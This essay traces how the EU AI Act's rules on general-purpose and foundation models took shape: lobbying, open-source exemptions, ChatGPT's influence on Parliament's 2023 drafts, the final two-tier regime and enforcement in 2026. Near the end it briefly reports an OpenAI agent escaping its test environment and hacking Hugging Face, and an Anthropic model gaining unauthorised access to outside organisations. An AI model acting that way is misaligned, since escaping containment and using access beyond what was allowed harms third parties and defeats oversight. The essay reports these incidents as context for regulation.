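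People other than the original developer can also test the model, as the comparison of paired applications shows. Brakel and Uuk implicitly accepted this, since two of their proposals depend on customers knowing things the developer does not. They wanted developers to run "know your customer" checks, like those in banking, to find out what each customer intended to do with a model and whether the customer kept to that. They also wanted customers to report failures to the developer, as people report software bugs.

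Brakel and Uuk expected these checks to apply to a select number of customers, which seems optimistic for a company that sells access to its models over the internet. OpenAI would also have learned from the checks what its customers were building, and some of those customers might be competitors. Brakel and Uuk therefore proposed wording to stop developers from collecting information that raised competition concerns.

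By July the two sides were closer on this point than the lobbying suggests. Microsoft had proposed a version of these customer checks for sensitive uses, and OpenAI also favoured them, according to Brakel and Uuk. A company that checks its customers has accepted some responsibility for what they do, but accepting a legal duty, with outside auditors and a regulator, goes much further.

### Small firms and open-source developers

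Both sides said, with some reason, that they were protecting small companies, but they meant different ones. A start-up that builds on GPT-4 benefits when OpenAI has to check the model, while one that trains its own model has to pay for the checks itself.

According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's AI Act so yesterday's AI*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer warned that compliance would probably be prohibitively expensive for open-source developers and many smaller firms, and that the Act might concentrate the market further. If they were right about concentration, the largest developers were lobbying against rules that would have weakened their competitors. Those companies either did not believe the prediction or disliked the duties more than they valued the protection from competition.

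Organisations that spoke for start-ups also supported the large developers' position. *For those with promises to keep* calls this odd because, in its view, the position moved all the liability from the big companies to the many start-ups that use their models. It reports suspicions of astroturfing, meaning campaigns that companies secretly organise to look like independent support, and a formal complaint by two members of Parliament. The complaint does not prove astroturfing, and the survey of start-ups suggests a more innocent explanation. If nearly half of them believed that the Council's definition covered their own products, they had reason to oppose duties on general-purpose AI even without prompting from Microsoft.

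Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to download and change, often for free. They can rarely afford outside audits, and they cannot monitor a model's users or withdraw the model once it is released. Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had argued during the Council's negotiations that imposing the full burden of compliance on these developers would encourage them to shield their models from public scrutiny, harming innovation as well as safety and security research. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* similarly warned that the Council's text could have a "chilling effect" on open-source development.

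Open-source systems divided the critics of the large companies. The Future of Life Institute wanted the duties to apply to all general-purpose AI, and the definition it proposed in July expressly included open-source systems. The institute had a reason, since a biased model in a recruitment tool does the same harm whether the firm paid for it or downloaded it for free. Mozilla objected to the "full burden", which leaves room for lighter duties, such as publishing information about the training data. An open-source developer could meet this duty at modest cost, and outsiders could check the result.

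In April the co-rapporteurs were still leaning towards the stricter view. Their draft exempted open-source AI, but not any general-purpose systems, even free ones that nobody had put to a high-risk use. On 14 April eight organisations, including Wikimedia, GitHub and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, objected in Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023). They accepted much of the rest of the draft's approach to open source, but asked the co-rapporteurs to exempt open-source general-purpose systems too, unless somebody used them commercially or in a high-risk setting.

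## How did the March draft lead to foundation-model rules, and how much was due to ChatGPT?

Parliament's committees voted on 11 May 2023, about six weeks later than the co-rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, had hoped. By then the two had turned their draft of 14 March into an article on "foundation models", the general models that products such as ChatGPT are built on.

### The postponed votes

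Reuters' *EU's AI Act faces delay with lawmakers deadlocked after crunch meeting* (2023) reported on 16 February that most people still expected a vote at the end of March, although the negotiators had just failed to agree on even a basic set of proposals. By 22 March the co-rapporteurs had a new timetable that would end the talks in April, according to Table.Media's *New roadmap for the AI Act in parliament* (2023). AFP's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023) still reported that day that Parliament hoped to finish its text in March.

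Reuters' *As AI booms, EU lawmakers wrangle over new rules* (2023), also from 22 March, gives two explanations for the delay. One is the size of the file. Benifei complained of having to talk to "some 20 MEPs [members of the European Parliament] every time". The other is that rapid advances such as ChatGPT were complicating the work. But Reuters adds that arguments over the rest of the law had left little room for generative AI, so ChatGPT can hardly have been the main cause of the delay up to then.

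The new plan was to hold a committee vote on 26 April and a plenary vote on 31 May. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* reported compromises on most points. On 19 April, however, the negotiators cancelled a political meeting that was meant to be decisive. Wallace (2023), in *AI Act talks in European Parliament will continue into May*, attributed the cancellation to slow progress at the technical level, while Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* attributed it to the new systems, which had led members to reconsider their plans.

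Both may be right. Kai Zenner, from Axel Voss's office, tweeted in March that the negotiators had worked through the entire text. The material that still needed technical work in mid-April was presumably the newest or most disputed, and the article on general-purpose AI was both. ChatGPT therefore probably explains more of the second delay than of the first.

### The pause letter and the Italian order

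In late March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to the institute, more than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute also wanted governments to set up auditing and certification for AI, which overlapped with what it was already asking for in Brussels.

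The letter came too late to have influenced the draft of 14 March. Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported on 13 April that Parliament's negotiators had rejected the pause. On 17 April, the dozen members working on the Act replied with their own open letter (European Parliament, 2023), in which they "took note" of the institute's appeal and called for "a complementary set of preliminary rules" for powerful general-purpose AI. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*, they thought some of the institute's statements "unnecessarily alarmist" but agreed that the technology needed political attention.

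This is good evidence that the negotiators had read the appeal, but weak evidence that it changed the law, because they had already been drafting the rules they were asking for for at least a month. The publicity may have helped them persuade reluctant colleagues, but no negotiator has said so on the record.

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT at the end of March. DW's *EU* (2023) explains that the Garante was concerned about breaches of data protection law rather than the use of AI as such. It told OpenAI to be more open with users about how it processed their data, and to get their permission before using the data to develop the software.

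No comparable document connects the Italian order to the talks in Parliament. Asked about ChatGPT at a parliamentary hearing on 2 March, Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, said that existing law already dealt with how such a system obtained its data, according to MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023). He was partly right, since the Garante could issue its order against ChatGPT without an AI Act. But data protection law covers only personal data, and it would not have made OpenAI test GPT-4 for the purposes the co-rapporteurs had in mind.

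### Eleven days in April

Coulter and Mukherjee reconstructed the last stage of the negotiations in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, a Reuters report based on interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. On 17 April, the day of the members' open letter, Benifei and Tudorache proposed that companies with generative AI systems disclose any copyrighted material they had used for training. Members from across the parties supported the proposal.

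Voss wanted to go further and make companies ask rights holders for permission first. The others rejected this as too restrictive for a young industry. Voss had steered the EU's 2019 copyright directive through Parliament, which makes the demand less surprising from someone who would soon complain of a "fear-driven approach" to AI.

Mangin reported in *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation* that some members would have preferred a separate law for general-purpose AI. A separate law would have required a new proposal from the Commission, which would probably have meant a longer wait than under the Council's implementing act.

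The political groups reached a deal on 27 April. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes a Parliament official saying that all groups would have to support the deal without tabling alternative amendments. The centre-right EPP secured a partial exception to this for the rules on biometric identification. The members confirmed earlier proposals on foundation models. The only significant late change would require companies to design and develop generative models in line with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

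Tudorache told Reuters that he was "positively surprised" at how easily the members had agreed, but the co-rapporteurs had already circulated duties for developers on 14 March. A week after that, Tudorache told AFP that they would propose rules for "foundational models in particular". During the 11 days, the members added the copyright duty and reached a final agreement, but the structure of the rules was older than Reuters' account suggests.

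The committees adopted the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (Wodecki, 2023, *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*). The full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the lawyers' network GALA (2023).

### From the March duties to Article 28b

Parliament put the duties of foundation-model providers in a new Article 28b and took the main ones from the March draft. Providers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, document those they could not mitigate, and examine their data sources for suitability and bias. The law firm Linklaters lists the interests they had to protect as health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Protecting all of these is difficult for a company that does not know what its customers are building.

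Article 28b weakened the March draft's requirement for outside audits. It kept the four qualities that the auditors would have examined and added two more, cybersecurity and "corrigibility", meaning how readily people can correct a model. But the provider now had to assess them by "appropriate methods", such as evaluations involving independent experts. An expert whom OpenAI chose and paid to take part in a test would probably have been enough, even without an auditor's power to withhold approval.

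The retreat had a practical reason. Holistic AI's *Regulating Foundation Models and Generative AI* mentions the lack of standardised third-party audits and of experts to assess these models. Parliament therefore asked the Commission and the planned AI Office to keep the rules under review. That was reasonable in 2023, when an auditor would have had few agreed tests to apply, though a legal requirement might have encouraged someone to develop them.

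The main addition was the copyright duty, which partly replaced the check on the legality of training data that the co-rapporteurs had dropped in February. OpenAI would not have had to prove that it had a right to use a novel, but the novelist might have found out that OpenAI had used it. Tudorache told the Associated Press that companies would have to make "a significant effort" to document such material. *Europe’s first AI rules* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2023), which carries that interview, describes the aim as letting writers and artists seek redress.

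A complete list of the copyrighted training material would have been close to impossible to compile. Copyright arises automatically, without registration, so it covers most of the recent text on the internet, and a developer would have had to list much of its dataset. Article 28b instead required a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the protected material, and left the level of detail to later debate.

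Open-source developers did not get the exemption they had requested in April. Article 28b applied to foundation models under free and open-source licences too.

### Did ChatGPT break the plan?

Politico's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*, from March 2023, described rulemakers going "back to the drawing board". That description is partly justified, because the Commission had classified AI by its intended purpose and ChatGPT had no purpose that fitted the classification. Coulter and Mukherjee note that the 2021 proposal used the word "chatbot" once, and they date serious interest in generative AI to after February 2023. In February, Tudorache had told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth.

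But he had also told Reuters in February that lawmakers were working on basic principles for general-purpose AI, and the co-rapporteurs had just tried to put AI-written text on the high-risk list. The negotiators evidently knew about the subject but were undecided about it.

MLex pointed out in reply to Politico on 17 March that member states were debating general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The French presidency's draft of May 2022 had already given developers duties on risk management, training data and documentation much like those in the March draft. AFP quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties as saying that when work on the Act began, experts had recommended rules for AI with a range of uses. At least in the member states' view, the plan had therefore failed on this point well before ChatGPT's release.

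MLex worried more that politicians might make the opposite mistake and rewrite the law for every product that attracted attention. At an event in the Parliament on 7 March, Stuart Russell had warned against rewriting laws to suit "the latest fad", because such laws would immediately be out of date. Breton made a similar point at his hearing, saying "Tomorrow there'll be a different one."

Russell can hardly have meant that lawmakers should leave large models alone, since he signed the pause letter a few weeks later. His warning is a good objection to the February entry, which was built around ChatGPT's most noticeable ability, writing text that passes for human. It is a weaker objection to the March definition, which would also cover a general model that produced no text for the public. By June, the text again partly reflected what was getting attention at the time, through its copyright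 duty and special rules for generative AI.

Uuk argued in July 2026 that ChatGPT had made the gap "politically impossible to ignore" but had not revealed it. He has an interest in this account, in which his institute gave an early warning and the rules he helped to shape were a success of the legislative process. Still, it fits the documents better than Politico's headline does. Tudorache, who had no reason to flatter the institute, gave much the same explanation in May 2023, saying that ChatGPT had removed any remaining doubt about "whether we need something at all".

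ChatGPT's effect on the members' attention is the easiest to establish. It probably helped to delay the committee vote, but then made agreement on the new article easier. Its influence on the content is clearest in the copyright duty and the clause on generative models. The duties on risk, data and documentation had precedents from 2022, although in Parliament's version they would have applied without waiting for the Commission.

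Even without ChatGPT, Parliament would almost certainly have had to take a position on general-purpose AI, because the Council's text contained rules on it and the two bodies had to agree on identical wording. The result would probably have been closer to the Council's postponement.

### The rules in force

France, Germany and Italy resisted the foundation-model article during the trilogues in late 2023, and the Commission circulated a compromise that shifted the focus to general-purpose AI, according to the public affairs firm Publyon. The negotiators reached agreement that December. The final Act refers to "general-purpose AI models" and divides them into two tiers.

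Providers must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source providers have only the last two duties. Models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm, face stricter rules even if they are open-source. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Helberger and Diakopoulos had left this kind of threshold open in February 2023.

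| Subject | March 2023 draft | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from the model | Manage them and document what remains | The same | Assess and mitigate, for models with systemic risk |
| Bias in training data | Identify and mitigate | Examine and mitigate | Describe any checks in the documentation |
| Outside assessment | External auditors | Independent experts, as one possible method | Providers evaluate models with systemic risk; the Commission can order its own evaluation |
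| Copyright | No disclosure duty | Summary of protected training data, for generative models | Copyright policy and a summary of all training content |

The final wording on training data is an improvement because a provider no longer has to work out which pages are under copyright before summarising them. Parliament lost a lot on risk, since a model below the systemic-risk tier can go on sale without the risk management that Article 28b would have required.

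A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. According to Uuk, its more than 20 signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The code brought back outside assessment by expecting signatories to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, with some exceptions.

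The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and, in extreme cases, order a company to withdraw it (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

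Lawmakers have postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so the firm with the CV-screening tool has longer to prepare (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The Commission is therefore enforcing duties that were missing from its 2021 proposal more than a year before the high-risk duties at the centre of that proposal.

The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The matter had become urgent that summer after an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog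 post.

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* and citing Euronews, that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. The exemption makes sense for a CV-screening tool, which can do little harm to applicants until an employer uses it, but much less sense for an agent that can attack another company during a test. The Commission probably has a stronger case where the model was already on sale.

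Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed since. The same issue summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, joined by Russell and two members of Parliament, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build its own capacity to check what providers report, since the most demanding duties still depend on the companies' own declarations.
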